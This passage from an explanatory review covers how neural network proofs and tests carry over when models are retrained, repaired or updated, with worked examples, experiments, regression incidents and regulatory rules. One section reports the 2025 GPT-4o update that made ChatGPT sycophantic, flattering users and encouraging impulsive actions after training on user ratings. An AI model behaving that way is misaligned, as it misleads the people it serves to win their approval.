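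The method can fail on a harmless update. Suppose a equals 1 again, but retraining changes h2 to ReLU(1.05·x1 − x2). Its highest value is now 1.05 × 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.53, just above the old limit of 0.5, although the margin is still at least 0.5 − 0.53 + 0.1 = 0.07. In such cases, Cheng and Yan calculate a wider range for the layer that failed and carry it forward until it fits inside an old range again. If it never does, the verifier may have to start over. *Online Verification of Deep Neural Networks under Domain Shift or Network Updates* (2021) argues that networks that keep changing need to be verified online, as each change happens, so the time that reuse saves matters.

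Cheng and Yan tested their method on a one-tenth-scale car that steers by camera. They fine-tuned its network four times in succession, and the safety property held each time. Checking the new weights took 37.5% of the original verification time in the first case and 4 to 9% in the others, assuming all the checks run in parallel. Verifiers at the time couldn't handle the whole network, so the proofs cover only the layers after the convolutions, and the convolutions' weights stayed fixed. The proofs therefore don't establish how the car responds to every small change in a camera image.

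A verifier can also reuse the way a branch-and-bound proof divided the problem. Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues (2023), in *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks*, store the old proof as a tree of splits. Each split separates the case where a ReLU is on from the case where it is off. Together the two cases cover every input whatever the weights are, so the splits remain valid after an update. The old bounds are no longer valid, so the verifier must recalculate them.

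In the paper's worked example, verifying the updated network from scratch takes nine bound calculations. Starting from the old tree's five end points takes five. The program, IVAN, also removes splits that barely improved the bounds, which reduces the number to three. If a bound is too weak under the new weights, IVAN splits that case further, so it can still find a proof or a counterexample. An earlier method by Ugare and others reused proofs between networks for few-pixel changes, patches and geometric changes, but it worked only with verifiers that can't settle every case.

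Ugare and colleagues tested IVAN on networks with 300 to 9,508 neurons after rounding their weights to 16-bit or 8-bit integers. Total verification time fell by a factor of 1.25 to 4.43 on image classifiers and fell further on ACAS Xu, the aircraft collision-avoidance networks. The speedups were largest on hard problems. One proof took 1.7 seconds instead of 75.5 because the tree shrank from 345 nodes to 28.

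The advantage disappears when the weights change substantially. After random changes of 2% to each weight, IVAN was 1.3 to 2 times faster than starting from scratch. With changes of 10%, it was slower on four of the five networks, and on one it took about 1.75 times as long. IVAN should therefore suit rounding and light fine-tuning, but it is unlikely to help when engineers retrain from random weights, because the new network's neurons may not play the same roles as the old ones.

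When only the last layer changes, Ugare and colleagues can calculate in advance how large an update the old tree can handle. For the margin of a classifier with a single output, the last layer's weights can move by a total distance of up to

lowest proved margin / greatest length of the list of values entering that layer.

In the two-input network, the interval proof gives a margin of 0.1. Since h1 is at most 0.9 and h2 at most 0.5, the length of (h1, h2) is at most √(0.9² + 0.5²) = 1.03, and the guaranteed distance is 0.1/1.03 = 0.097. This is cautious, since changing the weight on h2 alone was safe up to a distance of 0.2 even by interval bounds.

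*Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) describes how a verifier can save combinations of ReLU states it has ruled out, so it needn't examine them again in related problems. Reusing them is straightforward when the network stays the same and the new problem covers fewer inputs. After retraining, a combination that used to be impossible may become possible. In the example, no allowed input can switch h2 off, but some could if retraining changed its formula to ReLU(0.3·x1 − x2).

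### Keeping proved properties during training

All these methods examine an update after training has finished, when the property may already be false. Pham and Sun (2024), in *Certified Continual Learning for Neural Network Regression*, use the old proof to guide training instead. Their certificate for each property lists a range for every neuron. The procedure has four main steps:

1. Draw a few random inputs from the set covered by each certificate, label them with the old network, and add them to the new training data.
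2. During training, add a penalty when one of these inputs pushes a neuron outside its certified range.
3. Check the certificates. If one no longer holds, try to prove the property again.
4. If that fails, adjust the biases (the constants that neurons add) to bring the neurons back into range. If the ranges are too tight, widen them first as far as the property allows.

The table shows how many properties survived, with accuracy after retraining in brackets. ACAS Xu had 42 networks, each with one safety property. The image classifiers had to keep their labels under small changes to 25 test images, and the income classifier had to give the same answer regardless of a person's recorded gender. "Old data" means training also used 20% of the original examples.

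| Data | Neurons | Ordinary retraining | Ordinary, with old data | Certified method | Certified, with old data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 310 | 37 of 42 (89.3%) | 42 (90.8%) | 42 (89.4%) | 42 (90.7%) |
| MNIST digits | 864–944 | 0 of 25 (46.9%) | 23 (93.0%) | 25 (74.7%) | 25 (93.2%) |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,827–4,582 | 0 of 25 (37.0%) | 4 (46.8%) | 25 (33.0%) | 25 (39.8%) |
| Census income | 139 | 10 of 10 (81.9%) | 10 (84.1%) | 10 (82.6%) | 10 (84.1%) |

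The method kept every property and added at most about 9% to the training time. On CIFAR-10, it lowered accuracy by 7 points when old data were available. The first step, adding training inputs, was enough to preserve every property except one for ACAS Xu. Pham and Sun had to adjust biases only in that case, and the adjustment lowered the network's accuracy from 86.2% to 85.2%.

Ordinary retraining on the image data probably destroyed the properties themselves, not just their proofs. It taught the networks five new classes, and their low accuracy suggests they largely forgot the old five. The five failures on ACAS Xu are harder to interpret, because the verifier uses approximations and may fail to prove a property that is true.

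The CIFAR-10 properties were also very weak, because they allowed each value to change by at most 0.001. If values run from 0 to 1, that is about a quarter of the smallest step in an ordinary image file. Keeping these properties is therefore little evidence of robustness to changes that could occur in such a file.

A network can keep all its proofs and still lose most of its accuracy. Pham and Sun also taught a network the ten digits two at a time, without keeping any old data. After four rounds of retraining, all 25 properties from the first round still held, but overall accuracy was 34.2%. The network got none of the digits from 2 to 7 right, because no certificate protected them and they weren't in the last round's data. When 20% of the old data was kept, accuracy was 89.5% and the 25 properties still held.

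The certificates that remain at the end are valid, but Pham and Sun can't guarantee in advance that any will remain. If the last step fails, they recommend training a new model from scratch.

### Certified regions of weights

A stronger approach finds a safe region of weights before training starts and never lets training leave it. In the two-input network, let the weight on h1 also vary and call it b. Interval bounds then prove the property whenever

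0.5b − 0.5a + 0.1 > 0,

or a − b < 0.2. A simple region gives each weight its own range around 1. If b may fall by as much as a may rise, each can change by just under 0.1. Training can then use any data and any method, as long as a program moves each weight back to the edge of its range whenever an update takes it too far.

The region excludes many safe updates. If training raises both a and b to 1.5, the interval bound is still 0.1, but the program moves both back to just under 1.1. A slanted region could allow this update because it can let the two weights rise together without also allowing a high a with a low b, as separate ranges must.

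*Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to look for the largest such region in a real network. The method calculates interval bounds with the inputs fixed and each weight allowed to vary within a range, which takes at most four times as much computation as running the network once. Gradient steps enlarge the region, while a penalty discourages growth that might violate the requirement. A final check certifies the result. If the network has to retain several earlier tasks, training must stay inside all their regions at once, which leaves less room for new learning with each task.

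Their experiments certify a minimum average accuracy on the old task, not robustness around particular images. An update can therefore introduce negative flips as long as enough other answers remain right. The guarantee is also statistical when it refers to new examples of the old task. To be 95% sure of a given accuracy from 1,000 separate test images, they need a certified accuracy on those images that is about 3.9 percentage points higher. The margin is

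√(ln(1/β) / 2N),

where N is the number of images and β is the accepted chance of error, here 0.05.

The largest region was not the most useful because, as the program enlarged it, most of the growth was in weights that hardly affected the output, while the weights needed for the next task could barely change. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues therefore save smaller regions along the way and use whichever suits the new task best.

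In a test of this problem, a small convolutional network learned one pair of digits and then another. With an ordinary region, accuracy on the second pair was 20%. Using each weight's importance for the first task to choose which weights could move raised accuracy to at most 39%. When the program had a few examples of the second task in advance, accuracy reached 73%, although results varied widely between runs. The best setting with advance examples held 82.5% of the weights fixed. Certified training thus works much better when engineers know roughly what the next update will be for.

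Depth is also an obstacle, because a range for a weight in an early layer widens the bounds in every later layer. The early layers of a deep network can therefore end up almost frozen. In the CIFAR-10 tests, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues updated only the last layer of a ResNet18 after the first task. They also tested hate-speech and sentiment classifiers built on the outputs of large language models, but they certified only a single linear layer and left the language models unchanged. These tests gave useful lower limits on accuracy, sometimes without any loss on the new task, but they don't show that anyone can certify updates to a whole language model.

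*SafeAdapt* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) applies certified regions to agents that learn by trial and error. It lists every situation in which some action would be unsafe, and requires the agent's preferred action to be safe in all of them. To make this requirement suitable for gradient steps, it uses the total probability the network gives to safe actions. If there are m safe actions and their total exceeds m/(m + 1), the network must prefer one of them. For example, with three safe actions and a total above 75%, at least one safe action has more than 25%, while any unsafe action has less than 25%.

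In Frozen Lake, an agent crosses a grid without falling into holes. Anisimov and colleagues trained agents on one 4 by 4 grid and then on another with the holes in different places. The table shows how the agents did when tested again on the first grid, averaged over ten runs. Elastic weight consolidation is a standard method that penalises changes to important weights but gives no guarantee.

| Training on the second grid | Dangerous positions handled safely | Safe attempts | Average reward, first grid |
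|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 88% | 10% | 0.00 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 94% | 60% | 0.30 |
| Certified region | 100% | 100% | 0.90 |

The ordinary agent chose safely in 88% of the dangerous positions but still fell in nine attempts out of ten, because one bad choice on its usual path was enough to make it fall. All three kinds of agent solved the second grid every time, so the guarantee did not reduce performance there. On 8 by 8 grids, the certified agents did slightly worse on the new task.

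In a second game, the agent had to collect good apples and avoid poisoned ones. The certified agent stayed safe on the first task, but its reward there fell from 1.96 to 0.91, the same as with ordinary training. The certificate covered avoiding poisoned apples, but not how well the agent collected good ones. The method also needs a complete list of dangerous situations, which is easy to make for a small grid but not for camera images.

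### Repairing a network that has lost a property

If the property is already false, a program can look for a small change to the weights that restores it. At a = 1.7, the two-input network fails at x1 = 0.6 and x2 = 0.1, where h1 is 0.7 and h2 is 0.5. The margin there is 0.8 − 0.5a, so lowering a to just under 1.6 repairs that point, and it also repairs the rest of the square. Neither ReLU switches off inside the square, so the margin is linear in the inputs and lowest at a corner. Four inequalities, one for each corner, are therefore enough to cover every input in the square.

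Sotoudeh and Thakur (2021), in *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, extend this to networks whose ReLUs do switch. They divide the inputs into regions in which the network is linear and require the right answer at every corner of each region. Editing an early layer can switch later ReLUs on or off and so move the regions, so they use two copies of the network. The unedited copy determines which ReLUs are on, and the edited copy supplies the values. The output then depends linearly on the edited layer's weights, and linear programming, a standard method, finds the smallest suitable change. The repaired system needs slightly more computation because it runs both copies.

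In one test they repaired an ACAS Xu network on two-dimensional slices of its inputs. They report that their repairs, over three tasks, did little damage to the networks' other answers. But ACAS Xu has five inputs, so two-dimensional slices contain almost none of the situations it could meet. *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees* (2021) reports that their method doesn't scale beyond two-dimensional regions. The 2021 paper's method, REASSURE, also worked on images with 784 inputs. On a simplified collision-avoidance network with three inputs, both methods repaired all 87 faulty regions they were given.

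Many other repair programs alternate between a verifier and a trainer. The verifier finds a counterexample, the trainer corrects the network on it, and the two repeat this until the verifier finds a proof. One correction may not be enough. Suppose the verifier had returned the point x1 = 0.58, x2 = 0.105 for the network with a = 1.7. Lowering a to 1.65 makes the margin at that point slightly positive, but the margin at the corner is still −0.025, so the loop needs another round.

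The loop might never end. In *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks*, Boetius, Leue and Sutter prove that it ends for linear models and single ReLU neurons, under mild conditions, if the verifier always returns the worst counterexample. It may not end for neural networks with unlimited input ranges, and whether it ends for limited ranges, the usual case, is an open question. Most verifiers return any counterexample they find, and the loop is then not guaranteed to end even for a linear model. However, Boetius and colleagues saw no endless loops in their experiments, and these verifiers usually made repair faster.

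Repair has also reached transformers, but with narrower guarantees. In *WARP*, Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2026) edit the layer just before the final one in text classifiers. They list examples to correct and examples whose answers must stay the same, and give each a minimum margin. A solver finds a small change to the weights that would meet these conditions if the margins responded linearly. Because the response is not exactly linear, the program repeats the calculation and finally checks the real network. On two transformers, WARP corrected all the listed errors and kept all the listed correct answers. Its resistance to attacks outside the list was up to 18.8 percentage points higher than that of ordinary fine-tuning methods.

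The perfect score for kept answers doesn't count any correct answers spoiled by fine-tuning before the repair. WARP may first fine-tune the last two layers briefly to make the problem easier to solve, and Hsu and colleagues chose the answers to protect only after this step. They prove that each corrected answer withstands small changes to the numbers entering the repaired layer, but the proof doesn't show which changes to the text are safe.

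### New inputs, labels and designs

An update may also change what has to be proved. If the network must handle a wider range of inputs, the old proof doesn't cover the added ones, even when the weights are the same. The later part of the proof can sometimes still be used for them. In an example by Cheng and Yan, two inputs that ranged from −1 to 1 may now rise to 1.1. The old proof allowed a neuron in the second layer to reach at most 12. Interval bounds now give 12.4, but an exact calculation shows that the neuron can't exceed 6.2, so the rest of the old proof still applies.

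Cheng and Yan also use a Lipschitz constant, a limit on how fast the output can change as the input moves. If every new input lies within 0.02 of an old one and the constant is 100, no output can be more than 2 outside the old range. If the old outputs lay between 1 and 8, the new ones lie between −1 and 10, so a property that allows −10 to 10 still holds. On the model car, checking wider input ranges took 0.2 to 5.3% of the original verification time. However, the constant applies to the old weights, and retraining can raise it.

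Adding a label changes the property that must be proved. The correct label's score must now also exceed the new label's score, and the old certificate has no range for the new score. Pham and Sun made verifying the expanded network easier by adding new neurons that receive values from the old ones but don't send any back. If the old weights stay the same, the old neurons' ranges remain valid, and the verifier only has to check the added part.

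A completely different design breaks most of these connections, because a stored tree or a list of ranges refers to particular neurons. Differential verification can still help, since it compares two networks' outputs. *Reference-Tail Trust* (2026) lists it as suitable for any fixed pair of networks. But if the two networks differ greatly, the limit on their difference may be too loose to prove anything, and the new network then needs its own proof.

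Reusing a proof also requires the verifier to save it in a usable form. Ideally, a small separate program could check it, so that a bug in the verifier wouldn't pass into every later version. Verifying large networks often requires abstraction, which means replacing a network with a simpler one that covers its behaviour. In *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025), Elboher, Isac and colleagues note that the verifiers that could produce independently checkable proofs didn't support abstraction. They propose the first method for including it in such a proof, and describe the work as preliminary.

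## Testing and approving updates to deployed systems

Few deployed networks have proofs of the properties their users care about, so engineers usually decide whether to release an update by testing it. Finding no failures in testing doesn't rule them out, but it limits how common they are likely to be.

### What a clean result rules out

Suppose a new version passes n tests drawn at random from the cases it will meet in use. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^n. Setting that chance to 5% gives the 95% upper limit on the failure rate:

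(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n.

If a system passes n tests without a failure, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is about 3/n. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.0. After 3,000 tests without a failure, the failure rate could still be 0.1%, or 1,000 failures in a million cases. Lowering the limit to one in a million takes 3 million tests without a failure. If one of the n tests fails, the limit rises to about 4.7/n.

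The rule assumes that the tests are independent and resemble real use. Three thousand consecutive frames from one camera may provide no more evidence than a few dozen separate scenes. The rule also does not cover an attacker who searches for failures, as Sutton and colleagues showed by comparing random changes with changes found by search.

Using the same test set for every release weakens the result further. A version with a true failure rate of 0.1% has a 5% chance of passing all 3,000 tests by luck. If engineers train 20 such versions with unrelated failures, there is a 64% chance that at least one will pass and be available for release. Engineers may also add failed tests to the training data. Each of these versions would fail about three of the 3,000 tests, and training on those three cases could produce a clean result next time while leaving nearly all the failures outside the test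 set. Engineers can limit these problems by hiding some test cases from the people who train the model and regularly replacing those cases.

### Comparing two versions case by case

Suppose engineers run the old and new versions on the same 1,000 cases and find 60 negative flips and 80 positive ones. Accuracy has risen by two points. The other 860 cases don't help to decide which version is better, because both got them right or both got them wrong. If the versions were equally good, each flip would be as likely to go one way as the other, like a coin toss. McNemar's test, the standard test for paired results, measures how unusual the imbalance is:

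z = (80 − 60) / √(80 + 60) = 1.69.

Chance alone would produce an imbalance at least this large about 9% of the time (p ≈ 0.09), or 11% by an exact calculation. Both exceed the usual 5% threshold, so the gain is not statistically significant. The true change in accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from −0.3 to +4.3 points.

The 60 new errors are certain if the labels are correct and each version always gives the same answer to the same input. Models whose answers vary need repeated tries on each input, as in Xu and Wu's study. On similar cases, the negative flip rate is probably between 4.5% and 7.5%.

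| Cases tested | Negative flips | Positive flips | Change in accuracy | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 60 | 80 | +2 points | 0.09 |
| 1,000 | 5 | 25 | +2 points | 0.0003 |
| 10,000 | 600 | 800 | +2 points | below 0.000001 |

The first two updates show the same average accuracy. Testing ten times as many cases settles whether accuracy has improved, but it doesn't make new errors any less common. Engineers should therefore report flips (cases that change between right and wrong) alongside averages, and preferably examine those cases, because 60 mislabelled holiday photographs and 60 missed pedestrians call for different decisions.

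### Safeguards before and after release

A regression suite is a fixed set of important cases that every new version must pass. It is good at catching known faults that return, but it misses faults that nobody thought to test for. Adding saved adversarial images is not enough by itself, because they were made to fool the old weights and the attack has to be run again on the new ones.

Testing subgroups separately can reveal a loss that the average hides, such as worse results at night or for older patients. But if a group makes up 1% of cases, a test of 3,000 includes only about 30 from that group, and even if the system gets all of them right, its true failure rate for the group could be as high as about 10%. Testing many groups also makes false alarms more likely. With 20 independent groups and a 5% false-alarm rate for each, there is a 64% chance of at least one alarm when nothing has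 changed.

In parallel running, the new model receives the same live inputs as the old one, but only the old model's answers take effect. Every flip appears as a disagreement, but someone has to work out which version was right. If the versions disagreed as often as the two ResNet-152 networks did, someone would have to check 10,400 of every 100,000 photographs. Parallel running also can't show how people or other drivers would react to the new answers.

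A staged release can catch faults before they reach most users, because it gives the new version to a small share of users first. But it may miss rare faults. If the first stage covers 10,000 uses, a fault that occurs once in 100,000 uses has only about a 10% chance of appearing, and somebody also has to recognise it as a fault.

Rolling back to the old version limits the damage once someone has noticed a problem, but it also brings back the errors that the update fixed. It works only if the old version is still available and compatible with the rest of the system.

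Testing each model separately can miss faults that arise between models. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) gives a hypothetical hospital example. One system scores each patient's surgical risk, and another uses the score to set the sensitivity of the patient's alarms after the operation. The supplier of the first system recalibrates it on newer patients, which makes it more accurate for elderly people. The same score now corresponds to a different level of risk, so the alarms may work less well even though nobody has changed the alarm system.

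### An attempt at repair without regressions

Companies that buy these systems often expect updates to break nothing, as they would with ordinary software. Nakagawa, Tokumoto and colleagues (2025), in *An Experience Report on Regression-Free Repair of Deep Neural Network Model*, describe a trial of such updates at Fujitsu. Their network sorted pictures of cars into seven classes, and they had 10,186 images for training, repair and testing. They distinguished a weaker requirement, that overall accuracy should not fall, from a stricter one, that the network should not start misclassifying any image of the kind being repaired that it had previously classified correctly.

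Instead of retraining the whole network, they picked out weights that strongly affected the failed images but not the successful ones. A search program then tried new values for those weights, typically a few dozen or a few hundred of them. It scored each attempt by

share of failures repaired + α × share of successes kept,

plus terms that reward a lower loss. A higher α makes regressions more costly. In the strictest setting, a single regression reduced the score to zero.

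For pictures of partly hidden cars, the method kept overall accuracy from falling but could not prevent individual regressions. For front and rear views, it prevented both but improved accuracy only slightly. Accuracy improved even less when the researchers made these views rare in the original training data and common later, to imitate a change in conditions. When they allowed no regressions on either the training or the test images, the method repaired very few failures, in some cases one or none.

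Checking more of the old successes during the search unexpectedly led to more regressions. With α = 6 and 500 sampled successes, each regression lowers the score by 6/500 = 0.012. With 1,000, it lowers the score by only 0.006, so the search accepted more of them. The results with no regressions may be slightly optimistic, because Nakagawa and colleagues searched by hand through 66 settings to find ones that caused none. They conclude that nobody can expect a guarantee of no regressions on unseen data, but that protecting known cases is still worthwhile.

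### Three updates that went wrong

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT sycophantic. The chatbot flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes this to several training changes that had looked beneficial separately, including a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together, they seem to have weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

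The update did well in most offline tests, and the small group of users who tried it first seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and released the update anyway. The user trial was poorly suited to detecting sycophancy because OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the update had been trained to get good ratings of the same kind.

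The release finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, user feedback and internal monitoring had made the model's sycophancy clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night as a stopgap and began a rollback on Monday, which took about 24 hours. It later added tests for sycophancy and said it would treat behavioural problems as grounds for blocking a release.

In the second case, Waymo's driverless cars received a software release dated 20 August 2025. After that, a car that had stopped for a school bus might set off again while the bus's red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was out. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo submitted to the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, traces the fault to a new method of predicting what other road users will do. An existing feature moved cars out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. With the new predictions,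 the software sometimes classed a waiting car as an obstruction, and this feature sent it past the bus.

Waymo's monitoring detected the first known event on 22 September, and engineers identified the cause in October while investigating a rise in such events. Waymo installed the fix on all 3,067 cars between 5 and 17 November. It linked the fault to 12 traffic citations but no collisions. Waymo did not state which tests the August release had passed, or whether the new prediction method involved retraining a network, so the case is clear evidence of a regression but not of one caused by retraining.

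The fix also didn't end the problem. The school district in Austin, Texas, had recorded 19 incidents, five of them after Waymo wrote on 5 November about software updates, according to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*. Some of those cars may still have been waiting for the staged fix. But on 12 January 2026 a Waymo car passed another school bus for a different reason, according to a preliminary account by US accident investigators, NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The car had stopped and sent a remote assistant a question about whether this was a school bus with active signals, and the assistant wrongly answered "No".

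Tesla's case shows that a perception fault can appear without any retraining. On 23 October 2021, the company sent a software update to a limited group of early testers. Some cars then gave false collision warnings or braked for no reason. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 21V-846* (2021) attributes this to a communication fault between two chips when a car woke from standby. The video networks then ran less consistently, and the software miscalculated the speeds of nearby vehicles. Testing the networks on stored images would probably have missed the fault, because it depended on how the car had started up.

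Customers reported the problem the next morning. Within hours, Tesla had begun cancelling the update, restoring older software or switching off the affected features. It began sending out a corrected version on 25 October. The company received 39 reports that were or might have been related, and knew of no crashes. The staged release worked here because the fault was obvious to drivers and only 11,728 cars were affected.

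### Rules for changed models

Regulators have to decide which updates need a fresh review. Reviewing every retrained system would delay useful fixes, but without any new reviews, an approved system could gradually become a different one.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has the most detailed approach. Manufacturers normally need new authorisation for a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) describes how they can instead submit a plan for future changes along with the original device. The plan lists the changes, how they will be made and tested, and their benefits and risks. In the FDA webinar *Final Guidance* (January 2025), officials explained that these plans are optional and that changes made according to an authorised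 plan don't need another review.

In the December 2024 text of the guidance, FDA recommends testing a retrained model on data kept separate from its development, with acceptance criteria fixed in advance. Manufacturers should compare it with both the original device and the latest version, because small losses can add up. If each update may be one point worse than the last, five updates could lose five points. If a change doesn't meet the criteria and the failure can't be resolved, the manufacturer must record the failure and not release the change.

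One of the guidance's examples is a hospital monitor that a manufacturer retrains to reduce false alarms. The new version must give significantly fewer false alarms, and its ability to detect real emergencies must stay within a set margin of the original's. Both requirements apply to averages, so a new version could meet them and still miss some emergencies that the old one caught. FDA also has a list of questions for manufacturers, which comes closer to counting individual results that change. One question is whether they will rerun earlier patients' data on the new model and tell users if the results differ in a clinically meaningful way. Others cover high-risk subgroups, repeated use of the same test data, and criteria for returning to an earlier version.

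Under the EU's AI Act, a high-risk system that undergoes a "substantial modification" needs a new conformity assessment, which checks that it meets the law's requirements. Schnurr explains that a modification is substantial if the original assessment did not foresee or plan it, and it either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. If a system continues to learn in use, changes that the provider set out in the original assessment don't count as substantial modifications. Providers therefore have a reason to make the first assessment broad enough to cover more of their later updates.

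Routine retraining can count as a substantial modification in some cases and not in others. Schnurr gives the example of a hiring system that a company regularly retrains on the past year's applications. Retraining might slightly change the system's relative accuracy across demographic groups. In June 2026 the European Commission had not yet issued its guidelines on substantial modification. Schnurr suggests they could include lists of examples and, where feasible, numerical thresholds.

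After a substantial modification, the Act requires evidence that the system meets its general requirements, including those on risk management, data quality, accuracy and robustness, but it doesn't require a particular statistical test. EU guidance on product rules allows manufacturers to skip tests of aspects that a modification doesn't affect. That is reasonable for a machine with separate parts, but hard to apply to a retrained network, where a change to shared weights can affect almost any answer. The requirements for high-risk systems are not yet in force. For uses such as hiring, education and law enforcement, they start on 2 December 2027, according to the law firm Arthur Cox.

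European aviation rules are at an earlier stage. EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, published a proposal on trustworthy AI in November 2025. Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation* describes it as technical guidance in line with the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. EASA planned a second proposal in 2026 to build the general framework into the rules for particular areas of aviation. Until that happens, the framework doesn't settle what evidence a supplier must provide after retraining an aircraft component.

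UN Regulation No. 156, which applies in the EU and several other countries, focuses on how manufacturers manage updates to road vehicles. They must assess and record whether an update affects any system covered by the vehicle's approval, and obtain further approval if it does. If an installation fails, the vehicle must be able to return to its previous software or enter a safe state. However, a retrained network can make new errors even when it installs correctly, and the regulation doesn't set a maximum negative flip rate or any other statistical limit for such a network.

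In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles and don't need approval for each update, so the main check comes afterwards, through investigations and recalls. Waymo had finished installing its school bus fix more than three weeks before it filed the recall report.

### Keeping the old version

The simplest way to avoid regressions is to freeze the model. Its test results and any proofs about it then remain valid for the same inputs and software, and users can learn where it fails. Freezing is most attractive when the system works well, its surroundings change little, and a new kind of error would be dangerous.

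But freezing a model keeps its known faults. In May 2026, Waymo recalled software that might slow a car but not stop it after detecting a flooded lane on a higher-speed road, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Leaving that software unchanged would have caused no regressions, but cars could have kept driving into floodwater. A frozen model can also become less accurate as cameras, patients or roads change.

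In the example with 60 negative and 80 positive flips, keeping the old version avoids 60 new errors but leaves 80 old ones in place. If all errors are equally harmful, the update is slightly better on these cases. Keeping the old version is better if a new error does more than 80/60 ≈ 1.33 times as much harm as an old one. New errors may well be worse, because people have often learned to work around the old ones. But if the old errors include cars entering floodwater, the update could easily be the better choice.

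Sometimes engineers can contain a fault without changing any weights, as OpenAI did with new instructions and Tesla did by switching off automatic braking. These measures have drawbacks; Tesla's, for example, removed a safety feature. They are most useful for giving engineers time to test a proper fix. Updates confined to a certified region of weights are another compromise, but they protect only the properties that someone has specified and proved.
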